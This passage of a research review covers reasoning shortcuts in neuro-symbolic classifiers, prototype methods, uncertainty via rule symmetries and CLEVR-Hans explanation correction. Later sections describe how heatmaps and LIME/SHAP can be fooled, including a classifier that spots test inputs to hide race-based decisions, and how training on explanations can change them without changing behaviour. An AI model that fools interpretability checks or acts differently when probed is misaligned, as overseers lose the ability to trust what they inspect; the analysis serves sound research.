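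Suppose an expert wrongly states, as a hard axiom, that every image shows a red or green light. The system then rules out the possibility that an image has no traffic light. A green light is the only remaining explanation for "go", so the system infers one on every open road. A soft axiom would only make that conclusion more likely. Song and Hoehndorf prove that errors of limited size in soft axioms have a limited effect on the probabilities, while a single wrong hard axiom can exclude the truth. They tested the method on a six-concept version of BDD-OIA and on digit and logic tasks. They conclude that an ontology improves the concepts only if it resolves an ambiguity that the labels do not.

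**Several tasks.** The ambulance rule can serve as a second task if the same extractor also learns from emergency images, in which the ambulance stops only for pedestrians. Images with only a red light are then the only ones labelled "stop" in normal traffic and "go" in an emergency. Images with a pedestrian are labelled "stop" in both cases, with or without a red light. The extractor can therefore still read each of these two pedestrian combinations as either one, which reduces the 27 remappings to 2 × 2 = 4. It identifies pedestrians correctly under all four.

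The tasks have to complement each other, and it is easy to misjudge whether they do. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* gives an example with two training images, one showing the digits 4 and 5 and the other 3 and 2. Learning both the sum and the product of each pair leaves four possible readings, because swapping the digits in either pair changes neither result. The paper wrongly states that only the intended reading remains. A third task, deciding whether the first digit is larger, would exclude the three unintended readings.

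To process traffic lights and pedestrians separately, someone first has to draw boxes around them in the dashcam images, or an object detector has to find them. The detector's mistakes carry over into the concepts.

Reconstruction requires a second network to rebuild the image from the concepts, which is impossible if two different things have the same symbol. In an example from Takemura and Inoue, a network learns digits from 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. These sums also hold if the network reads 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2. Reconstruction would exclude both wrong readings because each gives two different digits the same value (2 and 4 in the first, 1 and 3 in the second). Rebuilding a street scene from a list of concepts is much harder, and the overview describes this remedy as impractical for BDD-OIA.

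Other easy remedies reward the network for using many different concept combinations, or for predicting the same concepts when an image changes slightly. They can help prevent collapse, but there is no proof that they reduce the number of shortcuts.

### Prototypes: a few labelled examples per concept

Andolfi and Giunchiglia tie each concept to labelled examples. Their network turns an image into a point $z$ in an abstract space. The prototype $q_c$ of a concept value $c$, such as "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", is the average position of its labelled examples. The probability of a value depends on how close the new image is to each prototype:

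$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{-\lVert z - q_c \rVert^2}}{\sum_{c'} e^{-\lVert z - q_{c'} \rVert^2}}.$$

If the squared distances to the "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" prototypes are 1 and 2, the probability of a pedestrian is 0.73. Training moves the points so that the decisions follow the rules and the labelled examples stay near their own prototypes. The model is then less likely to classify a pedestrian as something else if the image resembles the labelled pedestrians.

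Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled one image per concept value for the digits and for Kand-Logic, a task with patterns of coloured shapes. For BDD-OIA, they labelled 126 images with all 21 concepts. They also tried a simpler use of the same labels, pretraining an ordinary extractor on them. The table shows the average concept F1 scores with DeepProbLog.

| Task | No concept labels | Pretraining on the labels | Prototypes |
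|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Kand-Logic | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| BDD-OIA | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

Prototypes make a large difference on the digits. On Kand-Logic, most of the improvement comes from having labelled examples, since pretraining on them and on altered copies works nearly as well as using prototypes.

The result for BDD-OIA is much weaker than the paper's summary suggests. A score of 0.16 is still poor, and with standard deviations of 0.13 and 0.15, the increase from 0.08 could be chance. The drop in collapse from 0.82 to 0.35 is more convincing, but it shows only that the extractor used far more of the available concepts, not that it used them correctly. The theoretical guarantee requires all images of a concept value to lie closest to the same prototype. Handwritten sevens may nearly meet this condition, but pedestrians in dashcam images differ in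 size, position and lighting, and a single image can show many other things.

The examples also need to cover all the concepts. In Kand-Logic, leaving one concept value without an example reduced the score from 0.94 to 0.65, and leaving out two reduced it to 0.42. Coverage also affects a comparison between prototypes and ordinary concept labels on MNIST-EvenOdd. DeepProbLog scored 0.96 with prototypes, which included an example of each of the ten digits, and 0.01 with labels for every 4 and 9 but none for the other eight digits. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia combined those labels with a reward for varied predictions, DeepProbLog also reached 0.96.

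In *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026), Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues later made the method easier to apply to new tasks. Their system generates concept combinations that fit the label and gives more weight to those that also match the prototypes. Its digit accuracy was 96 per cent on MNIST-EvenOdd and 99 per cent on small sudoku grids, compared with 27 and 32 per cent for an earlier method without prototypes. They did not test it on photographs.

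The August 2026 revision of *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* lists ten remedies for shortcuts. Researchers had tested only four of them on BDD-OIA, including concept labels and prototypes, and none prevented all shortcuts. Enough concept labels can remove the problem in principle, and did so on simpler tasks, but nobody has yet shown this for real driving images.

### Reporting uncertainty about concepts

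If the labels cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a red light, the extractor should be uncertain which is present. But neuro-symbolic systems tend to be very confident about wrongly learned concepts, partly because most extractors treat the concepts in an image as independent. Suppose an extractor gives "red light" and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.5 each. The system then gives "go" a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the probability that neither is present. If the correct label is "stop", training penalizes this, and the extractor can avoid the penalty by becoming certain of one concept.

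A 2024 method called bears avoids the problem by training several extractors and rewarding them for finding different solutions. If half output only a red light and half only a pedestrian, all still lead to "stop", but the average probability of each concept is 0.5. According to the overview, five to ten extractors are enough. A newer method, NeSyDM, uses a single network that fills in the concepts step by step, so later ones can depend on earlier ones. Both methods show which concepts a user should distrust and which ones to label first, but neither removes the shortcut.

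Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, obtain the uncertainty from one ordinary extractor by using the symmetries of the rules. Let $G$ be a group of relabellings that leave every decision unchanged. They replace the extractor's probabilities with the average

$$\bar p(c \mid x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} p(g^{-1} \cdot c \mid x).$$

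In the driving example, $G$ can contain two operations, one that leaves the concepts unchanged and one that swaps "red light" with "pedestrian". If the extractor is certain that an image shows only a red light, averaging over $G$ gives a probability of 0.5 to "only a red light" and 0.5 to "only a pedestrian". The decision is still "stop" with certainty, because either one requires stopping. On digit tasks, the averaged probabilities matched the actual error rates better than those of an ensemble.

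The averaging also makes an extractor that has learned to tell pedestrians from red lights, perhaps from concept labels, just as uncertain as one that has not. The method therefore suits systems that have learned from decisions alone.

Symmetries do not account for all shortcuts either. If the extractor reports both concepts whenever it detects either, swapping them changes nothing, so averaging over the swap leaves the confidence unchanged. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) proves when symmetries explain every alternative solution for yes/no concepts. The solutions must form an affine coset, meaning that flipping certain fixed groups of values in one solution produces all the others. The number of solutions in such a set is always a power of two. The stop rule fails because three combinations mean "stop". The lamp with two switches passes because flipping both switches turns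 one of its two "on" positions into the other.

Checking only for swaps of two concept values can also miss shortcuts in which three or more values change places in a cycle. Takemura and colleagues give an example in which such a cycle satisfies the rules but no swap does.

### Learned rules and foundation models

Many concept-based models, including the knee networks, learn the rules that turn concepts into predictions instead of getting them from experts. Without concept labels, both the concepts and the rules can be wrong, which *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* calls a joint reasoning shortcut. A driving model might use its first concept for "red light or pedestrian", never use its second, and learn to stop whenever the first is present.

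Joint shortcuts can vastly outnumber ordinary ones, but some are harmless. If a model swaps the names "pedestrian" and "red light" in both its concepts and its rules, someone can correct the names afterwards. Renaming cannot separate two concepts that the model has merged, however. The remedies also help less when the model learns its rules than when the rules are fixed, because it can learn the right concepts from labels and still learn the wrong rules. In the knee networks, the radiologists' labels make a complete mix-up of two findings unlikely, although leakage can still occur.

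Foundation models, which learn from huge datasets before anyone adapts them to a task, might avoid some shortcuts. According to the overview, learning from images and captions plausibly has a similar effect to training with concept labels on many tasks. A model that has to match captions to street scenes probably needs to distinguish pedestrians from traffic lights. But the overview cites studies in which such models failed to recognize basic visual concepts. In other work, language models that had to invent both the concepts and the program for a task produced badly grounded concepts that still led to accurate answers.

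*Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) tested a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, on SDD-OIA, an artificial counterpart of BDD-OIA. Training on concept labels raised the model's concept accuracy from 0 to 37.33 per cent, and from 0 to 31.92 per cent on images from a different distribution. The initial score of zero suggests that an image counted as correct only if every concept was right. Combining the retrained model with fixed rules gave the most accurate driving decisions. A model trained directly on the decisions was less accurate because it struggled to learn the rules from the data. The study dates from March 2026, and newer models may do better.

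## Artificial scenes with a known false clue: does correcting the explanation correct the classifier?

In photographs of roads, façades or knees, nobody knows every false clue that a classifier might use. For *Right for the Right Concept*, Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020) therefore built artificial scenes, choosing both the true rule for each class and a misleading clue. They named the collection CLEVR-Hans after CLEVR, an older set of computer-generated scenes, and Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unrelated signals. The test scenes lack the clue, so they show whether a correction has changed the classifier's decisions or only its explanations.

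### The scenes

Each scene contains several simple objects that differ in shape, size, colour, material and position. The smaller version, CLEVR-Hans3, has three classes:

| Class | True rule | Clue in training and validation scenes | Test scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a large cube and a large cylinder | the large cube is always grey | the large cube has a random colour |
| 2 | a small sphere and a small metal cube | the small sphere is always metal | the small sphere is metal or rubber |
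| 3 | a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | none | no change |

Each class has 3,000 training, 750 validation and 750 test scenes. A classifier that relies on the false clues does well on the validation scenes and badly on the test scenes. CLEVR-Hans7 has seven classes, four of them with a false clue. Some of its rules involve positions, such as a small cyan object in front of two red ones.

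### Correcting a reason with a statement

The neuro-symbolic system first turns the picture into a table with one row per object. The columns give each object's position and properties such as "cube", "grey" and "metal". Stammer and colleagues had trained the network that produces this table on labelled scenes from the original CLEVR. A second network then predicts the class from the table alone.

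To find the second network's reasons, they used a method called Integrated Gradients. If $z$ is the table and $g(z)$ the output for a class, the attribution of entry $j$ is

$$e_j = z_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g(\alpha z)}{\partial z_j}\, d\alpha.$$

The method scales the table up from all zeros to its real values, averages the output's sensitivity to each entry along the way, and multiplies that average by that entry's value. Stammer and colleagues kept only the positive attributions. A red cube has a 0 under "grey", so "grey" gets an attribution of zero, even if the network rejects class 1 because the cube isn't grey.

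A person's feedback becomes a second table, $A$, of the same size. If the person states the true class rule, $A$ contains a 1 for every entry that should matter, and training adds the following term to the loss, where $N$ is the number of scenes:

$$\lambda\, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i}\sum_{j} (A_{ij} - e_{ij})^2.$$

The person can also state what should *not* matter, for example "never use the colour grey". $A$ then contains a 1 in the "grey" column for every object, and the extra term is

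$$\lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \Bigl(A_{ij}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial z_{ij}} \sum_k \log \hat y_{ik}\Bigr)^2,$$

where $\hat y_{ik}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ for scene $i$. This term grows if a small change in the "grey" entry would change the predicted probabilities. The sum covers all classes for a good reason. Once the network is almost certain of class 1, the logarithm of that probability hardly changes any more, so a penalty on it alone would vanish.

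One such statement applies to all 9,000 training scenes, whatever their class. No real users took part, because Stammer and colleagues simulated the feedback.

### Accuracy with and without the clue

They compared the system with an ordinary image network, a shortened ResNet34. To correct the ordinary network, they marked the pixels of the relevant objects in every training scene and penalized differences between these masks and the network's heatmaps.

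| Classifier | CLEVR-Hans3, with clue | CLEVR-Hans3, without | CLEVR-Hans7, with clue | CLEVR-Hans7, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.6% | 70.3% | 96.1% | 84.5% |
| Ordinary network, corrected on pixels | 99.7% | 70.8% | 96.1% | 89.3% |
| Neuro-symbolic system | 98.6% | 81.7% | 96.9% | 91.0% |
| Neuro-symbolic system, corrected with class rules | 100.0% | 91.3% | 98.8% | 95.0% |

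On CLEVR-Hans3, the pixel correction produced heatmaps that highlighted the right objects, but it hardly improved accuracy on images without the false clue. A mask has one number per pixel, and the cube's grey colour covers the same pixels as its shape, so the mask can't mark one as relevant and the other as irrelevant. The problem is even clearer with coloured handwritten digits. A network that had learned the colours scored 100 per cent in training and 23 per cent after Stammer and colleagues changed which colours went with which digits. When it mistook a zero for a nine, its heatmap correctly marked the zero, which had the colour of the training nines.

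Pixel correction did gain almost five points on CLEVR-Hans7. Knowing which objects matter may help more when the rules are more complicated.

The neuro-symbolic system also lost 17 points on CLEVR-Hans3 when the clue was absent, so giving a network named attributes does not stop it from relying on the wrong ones. Correction then raised its accuracy from 81.7 to 91.3 per cent. But for this result, the simulated user supplied the complete class rules, and someone who knows those rules could apply them directly to the table without the second network. The corrected network was almost perfect when it received error-free tables, so most of its remaining mistakes came from misread scenes.

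The single statement "never use the colour grey" is closer to what a supervisor could offer in practice. It raised accuracy on class 1 from 53.0 to 83.5 per cent, but accuracy on all three classes rose only from 81.7 to 83.3 per cent. Since the classes are the same size, average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96 to about 83 per cent. Perhaps the network no longer required a grey cube for class 1 and assigned too many scenes to it. Overall accuracy after correction also varied a lot across the five training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points.

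Later object-based systems still lose accuracy when the false clue is absent. The system in *Transparent Visual Reasoning via Object-Centric Agent Collaboration* (2025) scored 78.5 per cent on CLEVR-Hans3 with the clue and 52.6 per cent without it. *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (2025) found that a neuro-symbolic concept learner also lost accuracy on both versions of CLEVR-Hans. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) measures robustness by the gap between validation and test accuracy. On CLEVR-Hans3, the class rules reduced this gap for Stammer and colleagues' system from 16.8 to 8.7 points.

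### Changing the explanation but not the predictions

The class rules improved the system's reasons and its decisions together, but the two can also come apart. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, took three networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and trained them further to produce misleading heatmaps. In one version, the heatmap had to mark an uninformative region, such as the edge of the picture, whatever the picture showed. The extra loss term was

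$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \frac{1}{d}\,\lVert h_i - m \rVert^2,$$

where $h_i$ is the heatmap for image $i$, $d$ is the number of values in it, and $m$ is a mask of the chosen region. Apart from constants, this is the same formula that Stammer and colleagues used to correct explanations. Only the target is different.

The manipulation succeeded on 97.3 per cent of 10,000 images with ResNet50 and Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, while the network's accuracy fell only from 76.1 to 74.2 per cent. In another version, Heo and colleagues swapped the explanations for two objects in the same picture, so that the heatmap for "African elephant" marked a fire engine. The swap worked on about 95 per cent of the test pictures for the network VGG19, but hardly ever for DenseNet121.

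Heo and colleagues checked whether manipulation had changed which parts of the image a network used. They tested a version in which training suppressed the pixels that had ranked highest in the original heatmap. When they altered parts of each image in the original heatmap's order of importance, the manipulated network's score fell almost exactly as the original network's had. Following the new heatmap's order lowered the score less than choosing parts at random. The network was still using the same parts of the image, and the new heatmap was wrong.

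### Why this is possible

Training labels specify what a network should output for the training images. Most heatmaps also depend on the network's gradients, the rates at which its output would change if the image changed slightly, and the labels only loosely constrain these. Two class boundaries can separate the same images correctly but run in different directions, which gives them different gradients.

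A small made-up example shows how far this can go. Let $s$ be 1 if a scene satisfies the true rule for class 1 and 0 if it doesn't, and let $g$ be 1 if the scene contains the false clue and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that $s$ and $g$ are always equal in training. A correct classifier outputs $s$. Another classifier outputs

$$f(s,g) = s + (g - s)^3.$$

| Scene | $s$ | $g$ | Correct classifier | $f(s,g)$ |
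|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, class 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training, other class | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test, rule without clue | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Test, clue without rule | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second classifier's output equals $g$ in every row, so it depends on the clue rather than the rule. But on the training scenes its gradient is 1 for $s$ and 0 for $g$, just like the correct classifier's. Integrated Gradients doesn't reveal the difference either, because its path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) only passes through points where $s$ and $g$ are equal. No penalty on these explanations can distinguish the two classifiers if it uses only the training scenes.

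Real networks are flexible enough to change their explanations while still relying on the false clue, and the training data favour this. As long as the clue predicts the class, giving it up does not improve the predictions, so changing only the explanation can be the easier way to lower the loss. *intentional design*, an essay from Goodfire, a company that develops tools for studying networks, describes a similar difficulty. It argues that many attempts to use such tools in training fail because they work against what the model learns from the data.

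Averaging over more points makes the deception harder. Heo and colleagues could mislead SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over many noisy copies of an image, only by losing about 10 per cent of top-5 accuracy. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images for which the right class is among the network's five best guesses.

SHAP and a related method, LIME, do not need gradients, but they test the classifier on altered inputs, which are often unlike any real case. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) exploits this by using a detector for artificial inputs to switch between two classifiers. Real inputs go to a classifier that uses only race, and artificial ones go to a harmless classifier that uses an irrelevant feature. In a test on the records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, LIME ranked the irrelevant feature first for every test case, although all the decisions on real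 defendants still depended on race alone. SHAP was harder to fool, but race still lost first place in 84 per cent of cases, and 91 per cent of the decisions matched those of the racist classifier.

Slack and colleagues designed this deception, but a network trained to reduce a SHAP penalty could gradually learn something similar, because the penalty depends partly on the network's outputs for artificial inputs that have no labels. The risk is lower with SHAP-Backprop, which only reweights the detector's errors. Once training has used an explanation as a target, the explanation is much weaker evidence about the classifier. AI safety researchers disagree about whether to use interpretability tools in training this way. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends research on methods such as adding a probe's score to the loss. In a comment on that post, a critic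 of selling such methods to leading AI companies replies that interpretability tools have to remain a held-out test.

### Results on new data

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) examines how often this happens when nobody is trying to deceive. The study placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three false clues: a coloured square in the corner, a background that went with the class, or a tint over the whole image. The clue matched the class in 50, 80 or 95 per cent of the training images. Some networks trained with a penalty that pushed their attributions onto the garment. Others also trained on copies of the images that showed only the garment.

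The penalties increased the garment's share of the attribution by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy without the clue by at most 1.6 points. The garment-only copies improved the explanations less, but raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points. These accuracy gains are probably slightly overstated, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose each method's strength by its accuracy on the clue-free test images. The copies helped least against the tint, which also covers the garment, just as the grey covers the cube.

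In one setting, a combination of methods improved accuracy, made the network use the garment more and produced better-looking heatmaps. But the new heatmaps were worse than the old ones at predicting which pixels affected the output. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the heatmaps had shifted further towards the garment than the network's behaviour had.

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) had already found a weak connection between heatmaps and accuracy in medical images. Training with experts' masks helped when the test images differed from the training images, but closer agreement between heatmaps and masks did not reliably go with better accuracy. In an artificial task, they scrambled the part of each training image that contained the false clue. The network learned the right rule, but its heatmap still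 marked the false clue.

Other results are more favourable. In *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025), networks that learned from reasons as well as labels were the most accurate on clean test data, even after training with strong false clues. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) reports good accuracy on most of the unfamiliar image collections tested. For networks that classify graphs, *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) found that correct explanations usually helped on new kinds of data but sometimes did harm, which the paper attributes partly to imprecise or incomplete expert annotations.

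*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared several ways to correct image classifiers when training images are scarce and the false clue is strong. Methods that use explanations generally did better than the others. The most consistent one generates altered images that would change the classifier's decision and adds them to the training data. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) also uses this method, and points out that attributions can miss some faults, such as sensitivity to geometric changes.

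Expert reasons therefore seem most useful when they change what the network trains on. A supervisor who knows that grey is a false clue would probably do better to add scenes with large cubes of other colours than to penalize the attribution for grey. In the neuro-symbolic system, this wouldn't require new pictures, because a program could randomize the large cubes' colours in the table.

### Agreement or faithfulness

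Researchers also disagree about which standard an explanation should meet. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that an explanation that convinces people but misdescribes the model may be the worst case when it has legal consequences. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of convincing explanations an ethical issue. For example, a regulator who trusted LIME's explanation of Slack and colleagues' classifier would approve a system that decides by race.

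Faithfulness also matters to users who can't check it. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people tried to predict an AI system's decisions using explanations that were 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent correct. During the practice rounds, only the group given fully correct explanations did better than chance.

One argument for agreement is that people can judge it, whereas tests of faithfulness are indirect and can contradict each other. Faithful explanations can also be useless to their readers. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025), participants could not understand technical explanations, even correct ones, and wanted explanations related to patient care.

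A stronger argument for agreement is that a faithful explanation can describe a bad classifier. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that heatmaps of uncorrected networks can be highly faithful because they mark the coloured square. Recognising that a coloured square is a bad reason to call something a shirt takes knowledge of the subject. Since faithfulness is a standard only for the explanation, agreement with that knowledge is needed to judge the classifier.

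Even if the explanation is faithful, a classifier may disagree with the experts because it has found a valid reason that they lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself. After studying these concepts, four top grandmasters became better at solving positions that illustrated them. An expert graph written beforehand would have lacked the concepts, so a comparison with it would have counted them against the program. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that an ambiguous task can have several valid explanations, and advises against treating a single reference as definitive.

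Someone who favours agreement with experts could reply that an unfamiliar reason is more likely to be a false clue, like the grey cubes, than a real discovery, like a new idea in chess. Grey would also look like a discovery to anyone who had only the training and validation scenes, where it always accompanies class 1. New data can settle that case, because the clue fails once the cubes have other colours. Chess concepts can also be tested, because some moves are better than others whatever experts believe. Façades are harder because art historians decide which style a building belongs to, which leaves few ways to show that their reasons are wrong when a classifier's differ.
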